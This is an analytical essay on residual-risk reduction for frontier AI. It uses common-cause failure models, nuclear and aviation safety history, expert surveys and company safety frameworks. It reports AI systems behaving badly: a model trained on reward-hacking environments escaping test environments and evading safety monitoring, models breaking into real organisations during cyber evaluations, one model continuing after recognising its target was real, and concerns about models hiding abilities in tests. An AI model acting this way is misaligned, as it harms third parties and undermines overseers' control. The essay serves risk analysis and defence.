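Reliability engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when several components fail because of one shared cause. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the *beta-factor model*. Suppose each control fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of its failures comes from a cause that disables every control at once. The rest of its failures are independent. With $n$ controls,

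$$\Pr(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that every control fails from a separate cause. If $p$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, three controls all fail with probability $0.01 + 0.09^3$, or about 0.0107. That is more than ten times the probability for independent controls, and the shared cause accounts for 93% of it.

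| Number of controls | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 (always together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% | 1.00% | 10% |

With β at 0.1, adding a fourth control of the same kind reduces the probability of total failure by only about 6%, and halving the independent failures of the three existing controls reduces it by about the same amount. Halving β reduces it by about 45%. The probability can't fall below $\beta p$, which is 1% here, however many controls the company adds.

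The fourth control adds little protection because it is needed only when the first three have all failed. In those cases the shared cause is probably present, and the fourth control fails 94% of the time, compared with 10% overall.

The advice is different for a company with only two controls. Adding a third would reduce the probability of total failure by 41%, while halving β would reduce it by 23%. Adding controls is therefore a reasonable way to start, but it helps little once the shared cause accounts for most of the remaining risk.

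This simplified model assumes that the shared cause disables every control, though a real one might disable two out of three. Nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models that allow for such partial failures. The model also treats the controls as identical, which is plausible for three pumps of the same make but not for a content filter and a security team. Finally, it treats β as fixed, but an attacker looks for conditions in which every control fails, so a β estimated from ordinary use may be much too low.

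The nuclear industry estimates such figures from long records of component failures. AI companies have no comparable records, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of reliability engineering for frontier AI as still comparatively limited. The 0.1 used here is therefore only an illustration, but the existence of a floor doesn't depend on the exact value.

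### Causes that AI controls share

Engineers look for common causes by listing what components have in common, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. A similar list for AI controls might start with these five:

| Shared cause | How it could disable several controls | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and data | The same flaw makes a model more willing to do harm and better at avoiding its monitors | Experiments, plus theory |
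| Monitoring model | Two checks that use the same model miss the same cases | Theory |
| Supplier | A contractor's mistake affects tests at several companies | Statements by the companies and the contractor |
| Deadline or fast pace | Staff have too little time for any of the checks | One company's account of its own training |
| Management | Leaders overlook the same area in every layer | Inference from one company's account |

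The theory comes from Dung and Mai, who compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- capabilities grow to an extreme level or jump suddenly
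- models start to feign good behaviour early in training
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three techniques alone carries high risk. They call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't give a value for β. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions.

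Experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dung and Mai, support the concern about training. The experiments used a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training could fail to remove the backdoor even when combined, so the three methods shared at least one weakness.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more recent experiment. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. In the cybersecurity simulations, it misbehaved more than several public models and more than the same model before this training. This is fairly good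 evidence that one flaw in training can affect both a model's restraint and the monitoring meant to catch its misbehavior, although it comes from simulations that Anthropic ran on its own models.

Anthropic also discovered that configuration errors had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Monitors often read that reasoning, so an error in the training software could weaken them as well. Anthropic doesn't report that the errors weakened any monitors.

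According to the same account, by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. The two checks were not independent, because a warning helped only if a reviewer accepted it, and a rushed reviewer could dismiss a correct one.

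### The 2026 evaluation incidents

AI companies test how well their models can hack by asking them to break into a simulated network. In 2026, some of these simulations had a live internet connection by mistake, and models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July, Meta disclosed one in August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

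All of these tests involved Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' cyber skills. Irregular has confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI were part of one issue, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. It told the developers in late July. OpenAI also had a separate incident in July, the attack on Hugging Face, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own tests. These two had different causes:

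| Test | Cause reported | Part of the Irregular issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Unintended internet access after a misunderstanding with Irregular | Yes |
| Meta | Unintended internet access through a misconfiguration by Irregular | Yes |
| OpenAI, incidents in Irregular's tests | Unintended internet access after a misunderstanding with Irregular | Yes |
| Google | The same issue, according to Irregular | Yes |
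| OpenAI, Hugging Face | A previously unknown software vulnerability | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access | No |

The companies disagree about who was responsible. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, and Fortune (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to Irregular as well. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and Constantin reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation. If Irregular alone made the mistake, a developer could switch to another contractor, but a misunderstanding could happen again with any contractor until somebody checks the connection before each test.

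One shared cause can still produce many separate breaches. Anthropic's three incidents involved three models and three fictional scenarios, and the earliest dated from April. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Woodward accused Irregular of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like a single incident. Victims are right to count every compromise, but an analyst estimating how often containment fails should also count causes, because treating the four companies' disclosures as four independent failures would hide the companies' dependence on one supplier.

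Even within Anthropic, the failures weren't independent. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six that led to breaches. Four came from one scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Another badly chosen name could again affect several runs at once, a risk that the average rate of about one breach in 23,500 runs doesn't reflect.

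The false belief that the environment was sealed also undermined other protections, including the models' own judgement, which might otherwise have stopped them. Because of this belief, Anthropic had stated in its prompt that there was no internet access, so the models at first treated real systems as part of the exercise. The newest of the three stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The oldest recognised this too but continued, and the third reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

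Anthropic had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. In August, Anthropic admitted it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The incidents are therefore strong evidence of a common cause across companies, but within Anthropic much of the problem was that other layers were missing. The company had carried out a large security programme that spring but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. That supports including management on the list, because one oversight can explain several missing protections.

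Misconfigurations are also likely to recur. Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found various other misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a breach outside the test environment.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, have the model look for weaknesses in it under supervision, and monitor every test in real time. Testers should also make sure each challenge can be solved, because models often look for other routes when it can't. Verification would probably have caught the Irregular issue, but it wouldn't have stopped a model that exploited an unknown vulnerability or one that was deliberately given internet access. Real-time monitoring could help in all three cases.

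Testers should now also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, while the old statement becomes false. The model and the monitor may still share a cause of failure, because testers give both a description of what the exercise covers. If that description lists a real system as part of the simulation, both could make the same mistake. For a test that should be offline, a simple rule that ends the test whenever traffic leaves the network would avoid this, because the rule doesn't use the description.

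### Choosing a set of controls

A sensible first step is to check that every minimal cut set (a set of events that is just enough to cause the harm) contains an event that some control can prevent. In the made-up fault tree for an engineered pandemic, perfect safeguards on the public model and perfect DNA screening would together reduce the total risk from 9.4% to 0.5%. The remaining 0.5% comes from groups that steal the model's weights and make their own DNA, a route that neither control affects.

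The second step is to prefer controls that fail for different reasons. When controls back each other up, the benefit of a new one depends on how often it works when the existing ones have failed.

Suppose a company's monitor misses 10% of harmful requests. A second monitor built on the same AI model also misses 10% overall, but it misses 60% of the requests that got past the first, so together they miss 6%. Staff who check requests by hand miss 25%, regardless of what the monitor does. Adding them instead of the second monitor lowers the combined miss rate to 2.5%, even though they are less reliable on their own. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research on a technique that fails in different conditions from the others can deserve more funding than research on one that fails less often.

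Shared causes matter much less for controls that guard alternative routes. If attackers can enter by either of two doors and each lock fails 10% of the time, at least one door is open 19% of the time when the locks fail independently, but only 10% when they always fail together. The analyst should therefore look hardest for shared causes among controls that protect against the same cut set.

Safeguards and DNA screening are such a pair, since a group that bypasses the safeguards may still need a supplier to miss its order. Suppose the AI company and the suppliers use the same AI model to recognise dangerous biology, and it fails to recognise one virus in five. For those viruses, neither control works better than before. For all the others, both work perfectly. The risk is then

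$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 9.4\% \approx 2.3\%$$

The third step is to recalculate the total after each addition, and to include separating the controls among the options.

| Next addition | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Halve the chance that thieves steal the weights | 1.8% |
| Make it impossible for groups to make their own DNA | 1.7% |
| Give suppliers a separate method that also misses one virus in five, independently of the first | 1.5% |

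The separate method is no more accurate than the one it replaces, but it reduces the risk more than eliminating home-made DNA would. If it cost far more than better security, ranking the controls by leverage could still give a different order. After adding several controls, the analyst should also try swapping out earlier choices, because choosing one control at a time can miss the best combination.

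Dung and Mai apply the second step to alignment research and suggest combining two techniques. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. In *representation engineering*, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. By their analysis, representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception, which debate guards against, but it avoids most of debate's weaknesses.

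They say the pair would prevent almost all the failure modes they consider. But both techniques are vulnerable if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, so a third technique would help most if it addressed that condition. Of the seven techniques they examine, only Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, does so. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong reason not to use it. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice and whether developers can combine it with current training methods.

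## How far residual risk has been reduced in practice

Once a company or government has chosen its controls, an analyst can calculate how much risk should remain. Checking that figure requires data on enough accidents to show a change. Nuclear power and commercial aviation are useful cases because both industries mapped the causes of their accidents, acted on what they found and kept records afterwards.

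### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees and event trees, to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts the study's history in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. The project took three years and cost $3 million. Its team had to estimate the probability of a core meltdown, which had never happened, from limited data. The executive summary nevertheless presented very low probabilities with great confidence.

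Critics fiercely attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC responded by appointing an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and faulted the summary for ignoring the uncertainty. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* also lists flaws such as unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data and too little peer review. In 1979 the NRC partly rejected the study and told its staff to be careful with such methods.

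Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began with a small loss of cooling water, and the operators' mistakes made it worse. The study had identified both problems as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, while regulators were concentrating on larger failures.

This is some evidence that a causal map can find neglected causes even when its probabilities are poor. But Three Mile Island is only one accident, and a study that lists enough possible causes will probably include some that contribute to the next accident. The finding also didn't prevent the accident, which happened four years after publication. Official inquiries into the accident then called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, regulation, new designs and research priorities. Wellock thinks risk assessment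 became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe.

How far the risk has fallen is much harder to establish. The NRC later set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If core damage happens at a constant rate $f$ per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in $N$ reactor-years is

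$$\Pr(\text{none}) = e^{-fN}$$

Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for 40 years, or 4,000 reactor-years, without core damage. The chance of this would be 2% if the true rate were one in 1,000 reactor-years, 67% if it were one in 10,000, and 96% if it were one in 100,000. The record therefore nearly rules out the highest rate but barely helps distinguish between the other two, which differ by a factor of ten.

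Worldwide figures also include the meltdowns at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but combining them with American records mixes very different reactor designs and sites. A single tsunami disabled several reactors at Fukushima, so counting each as a separate failure would overstate how much we can learn from the accident about other reactors.

### Commercial aviation

Between July 1994 and January 1997, 13 major accidents involving US airlines killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. To pursue that goal, the government, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Robert Matthews, an analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who took part, describes CAST's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

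CAST began with the types of accident that killed the most people, such as pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. For this type, a team took ten well-documented accidents and wrote out the sequence of events in each. It identified what people had done wrong or failed to do, proposed interventions for each problem, 106 in total, and scored how effective they would be. A second team checked whether each intervention was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, achievable without a long regulatory process and acceptable to the public.

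Other teams repeated the process for landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and collisions on runways. Some proposals for landing accidents addressed problems that the first team already knew, so CAST merged the two lists. It also set up a permanent team to score every project against every accident in its records. If $s_a$ is the severity of accident $a$ and $r_a$ is the share of its risk that the projects would have removed, the total comes to

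$$\text{estimated reduction} = \frac{\sum_a s_a r_a}{\sum_a s_a}$$

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures an accident's severity in full planeloads. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. If the projects would have removed 80% of the risk of the first accident and 20% of the second, the estimated reduction across both is 68%. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, which together amount to 13.9 full planeloads.

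The teams studied one type of accident at a time, but the permanent team judged each project by its effect on total airline fatality risk. It estimated that the programme would cost $540 million over 13 years and had reduced that risk by 73% by 2007, an average reduction of about 0.14 percentage points per million dollars. CAST turned down many other proposals because they would have cost a lot for little further improvement.

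The figure people usually cite for the results is a larger one. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It also reports a longer-term fall in deaths per passenger. The three numbers measure different things:

| Reduction | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 73% by 2007 | The risk in past accidents, with and without CAST's projects | An estimate by CAST's own team, in AeroSafety World |
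| 83%, 1998 to 2008 | US commercial fatality risk at the start and end | FAA |
| 95% over 20 years, to 2018 | Deaths per 100 million passengers | FAA |

Matthews writes that the risk "declined 73 percent", but this is an estimate rather than an observed drop. The accompanying chart applies the projects to accidents from 1987 to 2000, so the figure depends on the team's judgement of what would have prevented them.

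The FAA gives no underlying rates for the 83%, and fatal accidents are so rare that the choice of years can matter a lot. According to the US government's *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), American carriers had 0.6 deaths per 100 million people on board in the 2016 fiscal year and 0.1 in 2018. This is also a fall of 83%, but by 2020 the rate was back up to 0.76. The underlying risk of flying didn't change that much in four years. The fall of 95% over 20 years is harder to attribute to chance.

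#### How much credit belongs to the method

The FAA credits the improvement to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a passenger's worldwide risk of death was one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one in 750,000 in the next decade and one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997. The risk roughly halved again, to one in 2.7 million, in 1998–2007, the decade of CAST's first projects.

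If the usual trend alone would have halved American risk by 2008, 50% of it would have remained. The FAA's figure implies that 17% did, so CAST and everything else beyond that trend would have removed about two-thirds of the risk that would otherwise have been left. This estimate is rough because the United States may not have followed the world trend. CAST's own share could be smaller if new aircraft improved faster than usual in those years, or larger if the earlier sources of progress were running out.

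Individual measures offer clearer evidence because they act on a known step. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, and the FAA reports that they helped virtually eliminate that type of accident in American passenger flights. Later, voluntary reports from crews revealed that some alerts seemed false and that pilots were starting to ignore them. An organisation that stopped monitoring the danger after installing the system would have missed this problem. Analysts in a separate programme, which pools safety data from government and industry, worked out what set off the unnecessary alerts, and CAST used their findings to develop two further measures. Crews then reported fewer such alerts.

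CAST also chose its targets well. In *Aviation Safety* (2000), the US General Accounting Office found that the wider programme to which CAST belonged addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of the fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. But simply ranking accident types by deaths would have identified the same deadliest types. There is no comparison airline industry that used such a ranking without the detailed sequences, so we can't tell from the record how much the causal analysis added.

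### Conditions that AI lacks

CAST could study dozens of accidents, most of which had been investigated in detail. AI has not caused a catastrophe that analysts could study in this way, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that an irreversible one would leave no chance to learn from it. Smaller accidents do happen, such as the 2026 breaches during cybersecurity tests. A team could reconstruct these breaches much as CAST reconstructed plane crashes, and the results would help prevent similar breaches but would be much less informative about a pandemic.

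Airliners also stay in service for decades, so an accident in 1990 could still be a good guide to the risks in 2007. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model can change which step of an attack is hardest. Touzet and colleagues add that engineers design aircraft from parts they understand, while developers train AI systems without a blueprint of their internal logic. Good behaviour in the laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave elsewhere.

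The third difference is that attackers and advanced AI systems may try to get around safeguards, unlike the terrain that aircraft warning systems detect. CAST's charts exclude all security-related events, such as hijackings, so its success provides little evidence of how well the method works against attackers, who can switch routes when a safeguard blocks them. Stelling and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI might hide dangerous abilities during tests, which would corrupt the evidence used to choose controls.

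These differences affect some AI risks more than others. Fraud and ordinary cyber attacks happen often enough to be counted, although attackers adapt. For an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control, analysts must rely mostly on judgement.

### Expert estimates of the risk after mitigation

The largest collection of such judgements comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

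The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further AI-specific mitigations. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks, with the relative reduction calculated from those figures:

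| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed at or above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5%. The experts thus expect sensible efforts to roughly halve the largest risks but leave a great deal of risk in place.

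All of these figures are opinions, and there are good reasons to think they run high. The participants study AI risks for a living and some volunteered for the survey, so they may worry more than other experts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a far worse catastrophe, with around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is a wide margin for deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

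The reduction is even less certain than the starting level. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a strict international treaty. They found the biggest reductions among the largest risks but couldn't tell whether those risks are easier to reduce or just started higher. They also didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost, so the survey doesn't show the leverage of any particular measure.

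Nor does it give the total residual risk. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$$

If the risks always happened together, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, 12%. The actual total depends on how the risks overlap, and some clearly do. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition is mainly a risk factor for other catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a joint probability from the list, and only a causal map could provide one.

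#### Which measures experts favour

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. They invited 303 experts, and 76 replied. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democracy; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including other serious threats to public health; and discrimination. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four areas.

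| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Limits set by an outside body that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |

High agreement doesn't mean a large effect. A measure could score 100% if every expert believed it would remove 2% of the risk, while one that half the experts expected to halve the risk might score only 50%. The three measures at the top of the table mainly produce information, so, like the regulator's test for dangerous models, they prevent harm only if someone acts on the results.

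Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. In the formula for expected leverage, this assumption sets the chance of success to 100%. CAST's second teams spent much of their effort on whether an intervention was feasible, which this survey mostly left out. At least 91% of the experts judged every measure technically feasible, but fewer than 8% worked in industry.

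Both surveys are better evidence of what specialists believe than of how much harm safeguards prevent. Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical evidence of effectiveness. A measured fall in real harm after a company introduced a safeguard would be much stronger evidence, provided the same harm didn't reappear through another company's model.

Companies also may not focus their efforts on the risks that the experts consider most severe. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, compared the AI risks that companies acknowledge with the severity ratings from the Delphi study and found no clear relationship. The rank correlation with the ratings for pragmatic mitigations was −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.20. However, companies may work on risks they don't acknowledge in public.

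### Developers' own assessments

AI developers know more about their models than outside experts do, but they also have a stake in how the risk is rated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". The card for Opus 5.5 in September raised the rating to "low". Without probabilities, a reader can't tell whether the risk rose slightly or tenfold. Nor can a reader tell from the labels alone whether the newer model is more dangerous or Anthropic better understands the same danger.

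OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because it was costly. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that a test result can stop a release, but shelving a release doesn't remove the risk from using the model inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from agents that OpenAI was testing.

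Companies' safety frameworks should explain how such decisions relate to an acceptable level of risk. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest scorers were Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

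Meta scored 41% on risk modelling and xAI 31%, while the other companies ranged from 4% to 29%. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, such as an AI that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and commits the company to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophe. No company published probabilities or severities for its scenarios, or made more than a minimal commitment to update its risk models with what its testers discover.

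Companies that scored well for risk modelling, which involves mapping causal pathways, didn't necessarily commit to strong controls. xAI had the second-highest modelling score of the 12 companies but the lowest score, 5%, for the measures it promised to take against the risks. Anthropic scored highest on those measures, at 41%, although its modelling score was lower than xAI's.

These grades are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share its evaluation results. The grades also depend on the graders' idea of good practice. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which develops risk models, and they took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI researchers had helped to write. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, one of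 the companies graded. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A fixed threshold, like the NRC's benchmark for core damage, is one way to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues want AI companies to state the maximum risk they will accept and use it to work out how much their safeguards must reduce the risk. Suppose a company accepts a 0.01% yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe, and it estimates from its risk model that the chance would be 1% without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove 99% of the risk. If tests show that they can't, the company should pause.

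A threshold lets outsiders check the company's decision and see whether the threshold is later weakened. The main difficulty for AI is that the risk estimate may be off by far more than the margin it has to meet. Companies also rarely state thresholds of this kind. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Five of the risks in their study exceed that level even with mitigations.

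British safety law takes another approach, which requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding controls until the next one would cost grossly more than the benefit. If a catastrophe would do damage worth $V$, a control costs $C$ and reduces the probability by $\Delta R$, and $k$ is how many times the benefit counts as grossly excessive, the control is necessary when

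$$C \le k \, V \, \Delta R \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\Delta R}{C} \ge \frac{1}{kV}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the control's leverage, so the rule lets a company stop adding controls once their leverage falls below a minimum. For AI catastrophes that minimum is tiny. If damage is $10 trillion and $k$ is 3, the rule requires any control that removes more than about 0.000003 percentage points of risk per million dollars. The invented grant for strengthening safeguards removes 0.029 points per million, several thousand times the minimum. The rule would therefore require far more spending on safety than a company might choose for itself.

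However, the rule doesn't limit the risk that remains. A company that had put every affordable control in place would comply even if a 10% chance of catastrophe remained. Regulators can solve this by adding an upper limit on risk that nobody may exceed, regardless of what it costs to stay below it.

Some people hold that no level of risk is acceptable for certain outcomes, such as human extinction. Established industries allow for a version of this view. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other events. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which an engineer can meet by installing a second, independent pump and showing that either pump is enough on its own.

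Nobody can yet give an equally firm guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave, because its developers don't fully understand how it works. Touzet and colleagues recommend research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, anyone unwilling to accept any risk of extinction from AI has to oppose building the systems that might cause it. A developer that abstains alone may just leave those systems to less careful developers, as with a one-sided slowdown.

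Choosing among these standards depends on values as well as evidence, and Touzet and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers. They sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set beforehand. Companies now mostly set their own limits. Several judge their risk relative to what competitors are doing, so if they all relax their precautions together, each can still claim to meet its standard.

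The people who would suffer most from AI risks have little say in how far those risks are reduced. In the Delphi study, experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers and governments. California's SB 53 gives the public some protection by fining large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. It also gives developers a reason to keep those frameworks vague, since a company that never states how much risk it accepts can't easily violate its framework.
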